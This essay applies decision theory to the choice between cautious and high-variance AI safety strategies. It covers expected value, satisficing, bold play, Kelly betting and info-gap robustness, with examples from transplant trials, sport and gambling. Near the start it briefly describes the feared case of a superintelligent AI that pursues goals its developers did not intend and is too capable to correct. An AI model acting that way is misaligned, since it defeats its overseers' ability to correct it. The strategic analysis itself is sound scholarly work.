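# When cautious AI safety strategies are not enough and high-variance bets become rational

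## The question and the concepts it needs

When the stakes are high, a predictable plan is usually the sensible choice. But if the result has to meet a fixed standard and the predictable plan will probably fall short, a riskier plan can offer a better chance of success, even if its average result is worse. People who work on the safety of advanced AI disagree about whether they are in that position. Doctors and patients have faced the same kind of choice for much longer, and with better data.

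For a 63-year-old with a higher-risk myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease in which the bone marrow stops making enough healthy blood cells, the drug azacitidine can hold the disease back for a time but almost never cures it. A transplant of donor stem cells sometimes does, and *Unveiling Myelodysplastic Syndromes*, a 2025 review, lists it as the only curative treatment, but it is dangerous. In *Comparison Between 5-Azacytidine Treatment and Allogeneic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Elderly Patients*, Kröger, Sockel and colleagues (2021) assigned 81 patients with a matching donor to a transplant and kept 27 without one on azacitidine. Within a year of the transplant, the treatment itself had killed 19% of the transplant group. Treatment killed nobody in the azacitidine group, according to The ASCO Post's news report on the trial, *Continuous Azacitidine vs Reduced-Intensity Conditioning HSCT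 in Older Patients*. After three years, though, event-free survival (roughly, survival without the disease returning or worsening) was 34% in the transplant group and 0% in the azacitidine group.

The trial is weaker evidence on survival. At three years, 50% of the transplant group and 32% of the azacitidine group were alive, but in groups this small the difference could be due to chance. Donor availability decided who got which treatment, so the assignment wasn't random. Fourteen of the azacitidine patients also had a transplant later, from a less well matched or other alternative donor, after their disease had progressed, so some of the survivors in the "safe" group probably survived because of the risky treatment. A second trial described in the 2025 review found a clearer gap, 47.9% against 26.6%, but its comparison group combined patients on drugs like azacitidine with patients who had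 only supportive care.

Whether the patient should accept the transplant, with its one-in-five chance of an early death, depends on what they want. They have good reason to accept it if they want to be cured, but good reason to refuse it if they mainly want to be at a wedding in three months.

In the AI version, the familiar treatment is gradual: developers test their models before release, monitor them in use, fix the faults they find and tighten the rules a step at a time. Suppose this will probably not be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The fear is that such a system would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and too capable for anyone to correct. Should somebody then switch to a plan that might work far better but might also go far worse? Candidates include an enforced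 worldwide halt to development, a concentrated effort on one unproven technical idea, and a race to build a powerful system before less careful rivals do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The choice is more pressing in December 2026 than it was a few years ago. The strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect, and some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years.

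### Averages and pass marks

A *cautious strategy* is a plan with a narrow range of likely results, built from familiar and mostly reversible steps. A *high-variance bet* is a plan with a wide range of possible results, some much better and some much worse than the cautious strategy's. Neither term implies that a plan is wise or unwise, since a cautious strategy can be hopeless and a high-variance bet can be prudent.

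The standard way to compare two such plans is by their *expected value*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability under the plan. If V(s) is the value of outcome s and P(s) is its probability, the expected value is the sum of V(s) × P(s) over all outcomes. The rule is to pick the plan with the higher expected value.

Which of two strategies is better can depend on how their outcomes are valued, even when the strategies themselves stay the same. Suppose a cautious strategy scores 50 or 54 on a 100-point scale, with equal probability, so its expected score is 52. A bet scores 80 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.7, so its expected score is 38. If every point is worth the same, the cautious strategy is clearly better. If all that matters is scoring at least 60, the bet is better, because it succeeds 30% of the time and the cautious strategy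 always fails. If the pass mark is 50 instead, the cautious strategy is better again, because it always passes and the bet fails 70% of the time.

The pass mark in this example is a *critical requirement*, or threshold, which is the standard an outcome must reach to count as success. Elections also have a threshold. David MacIver (2014) points out in *Another take on high variance strategies* that a candidate does not much care how many votes they get as long as they get enough to win, so the quantity to maximise is the probability that the result R is at least the threshold t, written P(R ≥ t).

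*Satisficing* means choosing an option that meets a critical requirement rather than the one with the best predicted outcome. The idea comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who coined the word in 1956. A year earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon had proposed that people often sort outcomes into satisfactory (worth 1) and unsatisfactory (worth 0), with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level. His example is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for the house. The obvious objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are acceptable. One of Simon's replies is that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must take or refuse each before seeing the next and never gets to choose between the two prices.

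Simon proposed this because real people lack the information and computing power that the expected-value rule demands. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim worries instead that the models behind a prediction may be badly wrong. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) contrasts the satisficer with someone who picks the option the models predict will turn out best. It also explains that a satisficer's requirement can be strict, contrary to a common misreading. For example, a regulator may require that a plant's probability of failure stay below one in a million per year.

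Ben-Haim's two extreme cases show how much the choice depends on the requirement. If the current approach is certain to meet it, there is no reason to change. If the current approach is certain to miss it, changing cannot be worse, whatever the new approach's odds. The second case is the clearest argument for a high-variance bet, but it holds only when failure is certain. If the current approach has even a 10% chance of working, changing could make things worse, so the choice requires comparing the odds of both approaches.

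### Odds that nobody knows, and dangers that do not wait

Comparing odds is much easier for the patient, because trials have counted the deaths and a doctor can give the percentages. Analysts call this situation *risk*, meaning that the outcomes are uncertain but their probabilities are reasonably well known. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from a more thorough kind of ignorance in his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. *Deep Uncertainty*, an overview for risk analysts, describes how later writers borrowed Knight's language to argue that in some situations nobody can define the probabilities at all.

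That condition is now called *deep uncertainty*. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, it can arise when experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its various states are, or how to value the results. Here the term refers to the second case, in which planners can list the possible futures but cannot agree on or justify their probabilities.

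AI has all three problems. There are no past superintelligences whose failures could be counted. Researchers disagree about what would make such a system safe, and they disagree very widely about how likely cautious measures are to fail. Some analysts would still assign a personal probability to each outcome and test how much their answer changes with the number. Others think such numbers lend false precision to a guess. Either way, "a 30% chance" of a bet succeeding is a personal judgment in AI, whereas a transplant clinic can base the figure on the outcomes of past patients.

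The remaining concept is *background risk*, the danger that continues or accumulates while one waits. The transplant trial illustrates it. Every patient had several rounds of azacitidine before anyone had a transplant. Of the 162 who started, only 108 reached the point where doctors assigned them to one treatment or the other. Twenty-six dropped out because their disease had progressed, and 12 died. By the end of this cautious first phase, it was too late for those patients to have the risky treatment.

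But 14 patients still had a transplant after waiting, and 43% of them were alive at the last follow-up. The harm from waiting therefore depends on how fast the background risk grows and whether the riskier option will still be available. In AI, the background risk includes whatever rival developers do in the meantime and dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war.

### What can vary when the outcome is survival or extinction

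The term "high-variance strategies" is ambiguous in AI safety, and the ambiguity causes confusion. Many people in the field treat the final outcome as binary, with humanity either surviving or not. If survival scores 1 and extinction scores 0, as Simon scored satisfactory and unsatisfactory prices, then a plan that gives a probability p of survival has an expected value of p. Maximising expected value is then the same as maximising the chance of meeting the requirement, so the apparent conflict between them disappears.

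The variance of the outcome also stops being a useful guide. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, it equals p(1 − p). A plan that raises the chance of survival from 5% to 30% raises the variance from 0.0475 to 0.21, while one that raises it from 70% to 95% lowers the variance from 0.21 to 0.0475. Both plans add 25 percentage points of survival, and nobody should prefer either for its variance. On this reading, "let's increase variance" doesn't help anyone choose a plan.

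The phrase makes sense only if it refers to something that affects the final outcome and comes in degrees. Here that is the quality of the preparation, Q, which includes how well the methods for aligning AI systems work, how early monitoring detects faults, and how well companies and governments coordinate. Survival requires Q to reach some level t, which corresponds to the pass mark in the earlier example. A high-variance bet gives a wider spread of possible values for Q than a cautious strategy does. If the cautious strategy would probably leave Q below t, the bet can have a better chance of reaching t, even if its average Q is lower.

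Reducing preparation to one number is a simplification, but it shows how much the choice between caution and gambling depends on t, which nobody knows. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy will set t low and think a gamble could ruin a careful plan that would have worked, while someone who thinks alignment is very hard will set t high and expect the slow, careful plan to fail.

Scoring the outcome as either 1 or 0 is also a simplification. Humanity might survive under a permanent tyranny, which few people would score as 1. Some failures are also worse than others. A patient who dies two months after a transplant loses the time that azacitidine might have given them, and a failed bet on AI could similarly make a catastrophe happen sooner. For anyone who cares about these differences, the probability of survival matters most, but the quality of survival and the timing of failure matter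 too.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for gambling on AI safety often go from the observation that things look bad to a plan. They involve three separate claims: that caution will probably fail, that a particular bet has a better chance of working, and that it is permissible for a particular actor to take that bet.

Even if caution will probably fail, a given bet may be worse. Suppose the cautious strategy has a 10% chance of success and the bet has 4%. Switching to the bet would cut the chance of success by more than half. A bet can also be better when caution would probably work. If caution has a 70% chance and the bet has 80%, the bet is the better way to meet the requirement. Pessimism about caution makes it easier for a bet to come out ahead because there is less to lose, but someone arguing for a particular bet must still show that it has the better chance.

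*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Jeffrey Ladish, 2022) replies to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a strategy that could plausibly work. Ladish grants the pessimism for the sake of argument and borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the losses, work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs"), and play as if one of them will come. This requires having an out. Ladish argues that the approach "doesn't give you license to execute bad plans," and that someone who cannot find an out should keep looking rather than seize on the nearest thing to a plan.

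Ladish also concedes that the world is more complicated than a card game. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, while someone choosing an AI safety strategy faces deep uncertainty.

 Nobody has such a list for AI, so a supposed out may turn out not to exist.

An actor may not be entitled to take a bet even when it has better odds. A surgeon who is sure that a transplant offers the best chance of a cure still needs consent from the patient, who bears the risk and can weigh the months they might lose against the years they might gain. A company that gambles with a powerful AI system puts at risk billions of people who have not consented, and it may also spoil other people's more careful plans. Whether the company is entitled to do this is a question of ethics, law and political authority, so better forecasts alone would not settle it.

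### Who chooses, and what counts as caution

The actors differ in what they can do and in who is harmed if they are wrong. AI companies decide what to train, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. Governments can regulate those companies, fund their own research, or try to negotiate a halt with other governments. Researchers choose which technical problems to work on, and funders choose which researchers to support. A funder who backs ten unlikely research ideas and sees nine fail has mostly lost money and some people's time. A company that releases a dangerous system because of an unlikely theory that it is safe could do irreversible damage. Both might call their decisions high-variance bets, but an argument that justifies the funder's bet gives little support to the company's.

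People also disagree about which plans are cautious. Halting the development of advanced AI is the standard example. Supporters call it cautious because it would stop development before the dangerous step, keep the world roughly as it is, and let work resume when the methods are ready. Critics call it a gamble because it would need enforcement across rival states, it might collapse halfway and leave the least careful developers in the lead, and the background risk would continue in the meantime. Similarly, some people see the gradual release of ever more capable systems as careful learning from experience, while others see it as a reckless experiment on the public.

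The definitions help somewhat here because they focus on how much a plan's results could vary and how many of its steps someone could undo. A six-month pause by one company and a permanent global ban with military enforcement are both called halting development, but the pause is familiar and easy to reverse, while the ban is neither.

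## Why falling short of a required standard makes variance valuable

The argument for a gamble that lowers the average rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose a plan's results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it measures spread in the same units as the results.) Success needs a result of at least T. The chance of success is then

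P = Φ((m − T)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is about 16% and Φ(−2) is about 2%. What counts is how many standard deviations separate the mean from the pass mark, and which of the two is higher.

Widening the spread divides the same gap by a larger number, which pulls the chance of success towards 50% but never past it. That helps a plan whose mean is below T and hurts a plan whose mean is above it.

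Suppose a cautious plan has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8, and a bold plan has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 25. If the pass mark is 100, the cautious plan's mean is 2.5 standard deviations short, and the plan succeeds 0.6% of the time. The bold plan's mean is only 1.2 standard deviations short, so it succeeds 11.5% of the time despite its lower mean. If the pass mark is 75, the cautious plan succeeds 73% of the time and the bold plan 42%. The plans are equally likely to succeed, at 28%, when the pass mark is about 84.7.

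For this pair of plans, that 28% means gambling is rational only if somebody thinks the cautious plan has more than a 72% chance of failing, not just more than 50%.

### The price of a wider spread

The 28% break-even chance depends on how much the bold plan lowers the mean relative to how much it raises the standard deviation. If it lowers the mean by c points and raises the standard deviation by d points, the plans tie when the cautious plan's chance of success is Φ(−c/d). Here c is 10 and d is 17. If both plans had the same mean, the break-even chance would be 50%. If the bold plan's mean were 60 instead of 70, the break-even chance would fall to 12%, and with a mean of 50 it would fall to 4%. So a gamble that lowers the mean a lot makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain that the cautious plan will fail.

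In sport, the opponent's score is the standard a team must beat. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, considers a basketball team that makes half its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-pointers. Switching entirely to three-pointers lowers the team's expected points by 10% and raises the variance of its score by about 90%. Skinner calculates that the switch improves the team's chance of winning only when it is behind by more than 0.39 points for each possession it has left.

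With 20 possessions left, that means a deficit of about eight points, which gives the team about a 6% chance of winning on the same approximation. A team five points behind is clearly the underdog but should still take the safer shot.

A team in the lead, by contrast, benefits from less variance and can gain by giving points away. In Skinner's example, the team can either give the opponent one point or allow a shot with a 50% chance of scoring two. The opponent scores one point on average either way, but giving up the certain point makes an unlikely comeback even less likely.

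A lower average score is a bigger disadvantage in a long game. If the plays are independent, a difference in average score grows in proportion to the number of plays, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number. Over enough plays, the side with the better average nearly always wins, so an underdog does better to keep the game short. Similarly, the result of a safety plan made up of many small, independent steps would tend to fall close to its average, because the steps' good and bad luck would largely cancel out. A bet with a wide spread needs a few large uncertainties, or many that go right or wrong together.

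Improving the cautious plan is often a third option, besides keeping it as it is or taking the bold one. MacIver compares adding a little to the plan's mean m with adding the same amount to its standard deviation s. Adding to the mean changes (m − T)/s at a rate of 1/s, where T is the pass mark, and adding to the standard deviation changes it at a rate of (T − m)/s². Adding to the standard deviation therefore helps more only when T is more than one standard deviation above the mean, where the plan has less than a 16% chance of passing. For the cautious plan, with mean 80 and standard deviation 8, this means a pass mark above 88. If the pass mark is 85, the plan will probably fail, but an extra point of mean still helps it more than an extra point of standard deviation.

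### Spread in the wrong place

All of this assumes bell curves, and variance helps only if it puts some probability above the pass mark. A plan that scores 90 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1 never reaches a pass mark of 100, because all its extra variance comes from the rare low score and none from scores above 90. Its mean of 80 and standard deviation of 30 would still make it seem to add variance to the cautious plan without lowering the average.

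In *Relaxing some assumptions from the "high variance strategies" post*, MacIver gives a neater counterexample, in which the result is either m + s or m − s, with equal probability. MacIver was studying the best result from a group of people, and found that with this distribution raising the mean is always better than raising the spread. The same holds for one attempt at a pass mark, because adding a point to either the mean or the spread raises the upper result by one point, but adding it to the mean raises the lower result too.

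The bell curve can also make a gamble look much worse than it is. In American football, a "Hail Mary" is a very long throw that rarely succeeds. Skinner supposes that it gains 50 yards with probability 0.02, while a short pass gains 10 yards with probability 0.25 and a run gains 3 yards with probability 0.9. The Hail Mary has by far the lowest average gain, at 1 yard per attempt compared with 2.7 for the run.

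A team that needs 50 yards in four plays should throw the long pass anyway, because four successful short passes would gain only 40. Each long pass has a 2% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8%. A normal approximation with the same mean and spread would put the chance at 0.05%. Skinner warns that this approximation fails when the outcome depends on one rare event.

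Many proposed bets on AI safety have outcomes more like those of a Hail Mary pass than a bell curve, since an unproven technical idea may simply work or not. For these bets, the useful estimate is the probability that the result meets the required standard.

### When nobody knows the pass mark

A basketball team can read the scoreboard, but nobody knows how good the preparation for superintelligence has to be. This uncertainty weakens the case for gambling. Suppose the best guess for T is still 100, but with a standard deviation of 20. If the error in that guess is independent of which plan is chosen, the s in the formula becomes √(s² + 20²). The cautious plan's chance of success then rises from 0.6% to 17.7% and the bold plan's from 11.5% to 17.4%, so the bold plan no longer has an advantage.

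The cautious plan catches up because it does well whenever the standard turns out to be lower than people feared. If the standard deviation around T is 10 instead of 20, the bold plan still leads, 13% to 6%. A strong case for the gamble therefore requires confidence that the standard is high, not just a high best guess.

Not knowing T also means that the probability of preparation being good enough rises smoothly with its quality, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at T. This probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is the *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). L is 0 when p is 50%, about −4 when p is 1.8% and about +4 when p is 98.2%.

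Suppose a fair coin toss either adds 2 to the log odds of success or subtracts 2. Starting from −4, a win raises the chance of success from 1.8% to 11.9% and a loss lowers it to 0.2%. The average is 6.1%, more than three times the starting chance. Starting from +4, the same toss lowers the chance from 98.2% to an average of 93.9%. The toss raises the average chance when the starting chance is below 50%, because a loss then takes away less than a win adds, and lowers it when the starting chance is above 50%.

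Real gambles are rarely fair in this sense, but near the bottom of the curve they don't need to be. Starting from log odds of −4, a coin toss that adds 0.7 or subtracts 3.3 lowers the log odds by 1.3 on average, yet it leaves the average chance of success roughly unchanged, because winning doubles a tiny chance and losing removes nearly all of it.

### Measuring effort in log odds

Yudkowsky brought the S-curve into discussions of AI safety with *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from 2017. An investor asks a security expert to help a company that is building trading drones and has barely thought about security. The investor suggests that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. The expert replies that chances like this don't move in percentage points. If the odds against the company start at 1,000,000 to 1, good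 advice might cut them to 200,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement that still leaves a chance of success that rounds to 0.0%. A project that starts at 15% is on the steep part of the curve, where similar help could matter.

The expert advises giving up on the company and, if possible, getting a better-led competitor started, rather than having the company take a wild gamble.

In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed that people who expect humanity to fail should measure their efforts by how much they raise the log odds of survival, a proposal known as "death with dignity". *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* describes it as a change of goal. Humanity either survives the century or doesn't, whereas a person's work can raise the log odds of survival by any amount. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

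Log odds are useful for assigning credit for work. Suppose nine projects each multiply the odds of survival by five, starting from 1,000,000 to 1 against. The chance of survival is 7% after seven projects and 66% after all nine. In percentage points, the last two projects appear to account for nearly all of the gain, even though the order was arbitrary and reaching 66% required all nine. In log odds, each project adds the same amount, 1.6.

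Log odds work badly as a rule for choosing between gambles. Someone who maximises expected log odds is indifferent to the coin toss at −4, because the average of −2 and −6 is −4. They are also indifferent at +4, where the toss more than triples the chance of failure. They would even refuse some gambles that would raise humanity's chance of survival. For example, they would choose a guaranteed 1% chance over a coin toss between 3% and 0.1%, although the toss gives a 1.55% chance overall.

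Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, also doubts that log odds are a natural scale for valuing reductions in extinction risk. Statisticians use them mostly because they are mathematically convenient. Howes does show one case in which small differences between low probabilities matter a lot. If humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year, cutting that risk from 50% to 25% adds two years to its expected survival, whereas cutting it from 1% to 0.5% adds 100. But this example involves a risk that recurs every year and is already low, so it doesn't support treating 0.0001% and 0.0005% as importantly different when humanity gets a single attempt.

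### Bold play

Most plans allow a series of decisions rather than a single toss, so planners must choose how much to risk at each step. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage answered this question for gamblers in a 1965 book. In their problem, a gambler with a limited sum of money tries to reach a fixed target by making even-money bets, and stops on reaching the target or going broke. *Bold play* means staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

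Suppose the gambler has 25 and needs 100. Bold play takes two wins in a row, from 25 to 50 and then to 100, so it succeeds with probability p², where p is the chance of winning each bet. For fixed stakes of 1, Siegrist derives the chance of success in the article *How to Gamble If You Must* as ((q/p)^25 − 1)/((q/p)^100 − 1), where q = 1 − p. The same formula applies to larger fixed stakes, with smaller exponents.

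| Stake on each bet | Success if bets win 40% of the time | Success if bets win 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 in 10¹⁴ | 99.996% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 87% |
| 25 | 12% | 42% |
| Bold play | 16% | 36% |

When the odds are against the gambler, small stakes have almost no chance of reaching the target, while bold play has a chance of about one in six. Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy does better than bold play. When the odds favour the gambler, the smallest stake is best.

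Caution fails here more because it prolongs a losing game than because it lowers variance. The gambler starts with 25 and needs 100. With a 40% chance of winning each bet, he loses on average 20% of every unit staked. Bold play stakes 45 in total on average, so it loses 9 and leaves an average of 16. Since bold play ends with either 0 or 100, this means a 16% chance of reaching 100. Unit stakes take 125 bets on average, and a 20% loss on 125 uses up the whole 25.

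Bold play therefore has both a better average result and a better chance of success than timid play in this game. The gambler could also leave the casino, which would keep all 25 but give no chance of reaching 100. Someone who cared only about average wealth would leave, so only someone who needs the 100 has a reason to play.

A gambler can be bold without staking everything at once. Siegrist shows that bold play is one of infinitely many best strategies when the odds are unfavourable. A gambler who has 40 and needs 100 could stake all of it, or stake 10 to try to reach 50 first. The chance of reaching 100 is the same either way, and someone who loses the 10 still has 30 left.

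The theorem also depends on its exact assumptions. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, studies casinos that limit the size of a bet. If the limit is 30, a gambler who has 49 and needs 100 could bet the full 30. Losing would leave 19, and three wins would then bring the total to 38, 68 and 98, just short of the target. Betting 29 and losing would leave 20, and three wins would bring the total to 40, 70 and 100. If wins are rare enough, the smaller bet is better. Schweinsberg proves that for some limits, however close to fair the bets are, there are fortunes at which the gambler should bet slightly less than bold play requires. Dubins also found that bold play can stop being best when the chance of winning changes with the gambler's fortune. This matters outside casinos because an organisation that has used up most of its money or trust often has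 worse odds on its next attempt.

### Deadlines

Small bets take longer to reach a target. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) describes a gambler who wants to turn 100 into 200 and wins 60% of bets. Betting 1 at a time succeeds almost surely but takes about 500 rounds. Betting roughly a tenth of the gambler's money each time succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds on average. Bold play, which here means betting all 100 at once, takes one round and succeeds 60% of the time.

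They then add a loan shark who will kill the gambler unless paid by a fixed round. With one round left, the only hope is to stake everything. With three rounds left, the best first stake is 50, and the gambler has a 64.8% chance of succeeding by winning any two rounds. So a deadline can force someone with good odds to take large risks when it would otherwise have been wise to go slowly.

An investor who wants the best chance of reaching a target by a deadline faces a smoother version of the same problem. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) describes Browne's solution. Let w be the fraction of the target the investor holds, k the risky asset's extra return per unit of volatility, and τ the time left. The best achievable chance is Φ(Φ⁻¹(w) + k√τ). With k = 0.5, an investor who holds a quarter of the target has a 63% chance with four years left and a 43% chance with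 one, and the chance falls toward 25% as time runs out. For a given fortune, the share the investor should put at risk doubles each time the remaining time falls by three quarters, so it grows without limit as the deadline approaches.

Worse conditions can also call for more risk. *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (Liang, Strub and colleagues, 2026) models an investor who wants to reach a goal as early as possible and gets partial credit for coming close by the deadline. This investor should sometimes hold more of a risky asset when its expected return falls, whereas ordinary investment theory recommends holding less. The safe asset protects the investor's wealth but guarantees missing the goal. A more impatient investor also takes bigger risks, which make both an early success and a large shortfall more likely.

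### The case for keeping something back

The best-known argument against staking everything is the *Kelly criterion*, which John Kelly of Bell Labs described in 1956. A gambler who follows it stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and hence its long-run growth rate. For even-money bets won with probability p, that fraction is 2p − 1, or 20% when p is 60%.

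A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten such bets multiplies their money by 6.2 on average. That average comes entirely from the 0.6% of cases in which every bet wins, and in the other 99.4% the gambler goes broke. The Kelly gambler has a lower average, but their wealth typically grows by about 2% a bet and they never go broke. Anyone who can keep playing a favourable game has a strong reason not to risk losing everything. A society that expects many more chances to gain from new technology would have a similar reason not to stake its survival on one of them.

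Kelly's argument assumes that play continues. Ekhad and Zeilberger list its other assumptions, including that money is infinitely divisible and that the opponent can never run out of it. When bets are unfavourable, the formula gives a negative fraction, which means the gambler should not play. This does not help someone who faces ruin if they don't play.

Background risk can make bold play the better choice if it is large enough. Suppose the gambler with 25 who needs 100 and wins 60% of bets also faces a small chance of ruin in each round, whatever the gambler does. If that chance is 0.1%, stakes of 1 succeed 69% of the time, stakes of 5 succeed 81% of the time and bold play still succeeds only 36% of the time. If it is 5%, stakes of 1 succeed about once in a million attempts, stakes of 5 succeed 6.5% of the time and bold play 32%.

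"We are doomed anyway" can be a good reason to abandon small stakes, but only if doom is coming fast compared with the time the careful approach needs. The choice also depends on the aim. According to *Maximising Survival, Growth, and Goal Reaching Under Borrowing Constraints* (2012), an investor who wants only to put off ruin for as long as possible should keep to the Kelly strategy even in an unfavourable market. Someone who values every extra year before a catastrophe may reasonably refuse a bet that someone who cares only about final survival would take.

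Misjudging the background risk in either direction greatly reduces a gambler's chance of success. A gambler who plays boldly because they believe the risk is 5% a round, when it is really 0.1%, has a 36% chance instead of a possible 81%. One who stakes 5 at a time because they believe the risk is 0.1%, when it is really 5%, has a 6.5% chance instead of a possible 32%.

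## Info-gap theory: choosing between a familiar option and a promising, uncertain one

The gambler in these calculations always knows the chance of winning a bet, but someone choosing a plan for advanced AI doesn't know the chance that it will work. Info-gap theory is Ben-Haim's method for comparing options when the probabilities are unknown. It began in engineering, and researchers have since used it in economics, conservation and other fields. An *info-gap* is the difference between what someone knows and what they would need to know to decide responsibly. In the comments under a blog post, *Managing innovation dilemmas*, Ben-Haim agrees that anyone who knows the probabilities should use them.

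### How wrong the estimate can be

The analyst starts with a best estimate of an option's result and an *error scale*, a rough measure of how far off that estimate might be. The analyst then draws wider and wider ranges around the estimate. If the estimate is 70 and the error scale is 5, errors of up to one error scale give a range of 65 to 75, and errors of up to two give 60 to 80. These ranges are *nested*, meaning each contains the one before. The number of error scales, h, is the *horizon of uncertainty*. It has no upper limit, because the analyst doesn't know how wrong the estimate could be and so can't name a worst case.

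Next comes the critical requirement. An option's *robustness* is the largest h at which even the worst result in the range still meets the requirement. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001), the definition is

robustness = max {h : worst result within horizon h ≥ requirement}

In the simplest case, the worst result within horizon h is the estimate minus h error scales. Setting that equal to the requirement and solving for h gives the formula in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020):

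robustness = (estimate − requirement) / error scale, or 0 if this is negative

With an estimate of 70, an error scale of 5 and a requirement of 60, the robustness is 2. The estimate can be wrong by two error scales, or 10 points, and the option will still meet the requirement.

*Opportuneness* is the mirror image. The analyst picks a hoped-for outcome and finds the smallest h at which the best result in the range reaches it. In the simplest case this works out as

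opportuneness = (hoped-for outcome − estimate) / error scale

A low opportuneness value is better because a small favourable error would be enough to reach the hoped-for outcome. The value is 0 if the estimate already reaches that outcome. For the same option and a hoped-for outcome of 80, opportuneness is also 2. The robustness of 2 means that the option is guaranteed to score at least 60 as long as errors stay within two error scales, whereas the opportuneness of 2 means only that errors of that size could raise the score to 80.

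Robustness falls as the requirement rises, and it reaches zero when the requirement equals the estimate. Ben-Haim (2016) concludes in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* that a predicted outcome is a poor basis for choosing a design, since the slightest unfavourable error would make the design fall short of it.

### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim uses the term *innovation dilemma* for a choice between a familiar option that may not be adequate and a new one that looks significantly better but is much more uncertain. The dilemma arises with new medicines, farming methods and weapons. Under info-gap theory, the right choice depends on what the chooser needs.

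Suppose the familiar option has an estimate of 70 and an error scale of 5, and the innovation has an estimate of 90 and an error scale of 20.

| Requirement | Robustness of the familiar option | Robustness of the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 63.3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 65 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Someone who went by the estimates alone would always choose the innovation, but someone who wants the most robust option would choose the familiar one if the requirement is below about 63.3 and the innovation if it is higher. At a requirement of 60, the innovation has 30 points to spare and the familiar option has only 10. But the innovation's error scale is four times as large, so its 30 points offer less protection against error than the familiar option's 10.

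According to the lecture notes, the preference reverses at some positive requirement only if the option with the higher estimate has the lower ratio of estimate to error scale. Here the innovation's ratio is 4.5 and the familiar option's is 14. If the innovation's error scale were 6 instead of 20, its ratio would be 15, and it would be the more robust option at every requirement from zero up to its estimate of 90.

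Ben-Haim's 2016 paper works through a real engineering case, whether to polish a hole after drilling it in a metal plate. Stress builds up around the edge of a hole. Engineers measure this with a stress concentration factor, and lower is better. An unpolished hole should be almost perfectly round, with a predicted factor of 2.0, but drilling can leave small blemishes that greatly increase the stress. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly off-round, which raises the predicted factor to 2.9. The robustness curves for the two options cross at 3.3. A designer who can accept a factor above 3.3 should polish the hole, and one who needs a lower factor should leave it unpolished, even though it might have a blemish.

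So a demanding requirement can justify the more uncertain option without appealing to desperation. In both examples, though, the uncertain option also has the better estimated outcome. High-variance bets in AI safety are often worse on average than the cautious plan, and info-gap theory gives those bets much less support.

### When both estimates fall short

Suppose the requirement is 80. The cautious plan has an estimate of 70 and an error scale of 5, and the bold plan has an estimate of 60 and an error scale of 25. Both estimates fall below the requirement, so both plans have a robustness of zero, and robustness gives no reason to prefer either one.

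The literature mostly omits the situation in which no option meets the requirement at its estimate. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and the theory's most persistent critic, assumes that every option meets the requirement at its estimate, since an analyst can drop the others at the outset. Here that would leave no options. Ben-Haim's 2001 paper keeps options that miss the requirement at their estimates and sets their robustness to zero, on the ground that they could not succeed whatever happened. That claim is too strong, because the bold plan will succeed if its estimate turns out to be 20 points too low.

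The plans do differ in opportuneness. For a hoped-for outcome of 80, the cautious plan's opportuneness is (80 − 70)/5 = 2 and the bold plan's is (80 − 60)/25 = 0.8. The bold plan has to beat its estimate by 20 points rather than 10, but this is a smaller error relative to its uncertainty.

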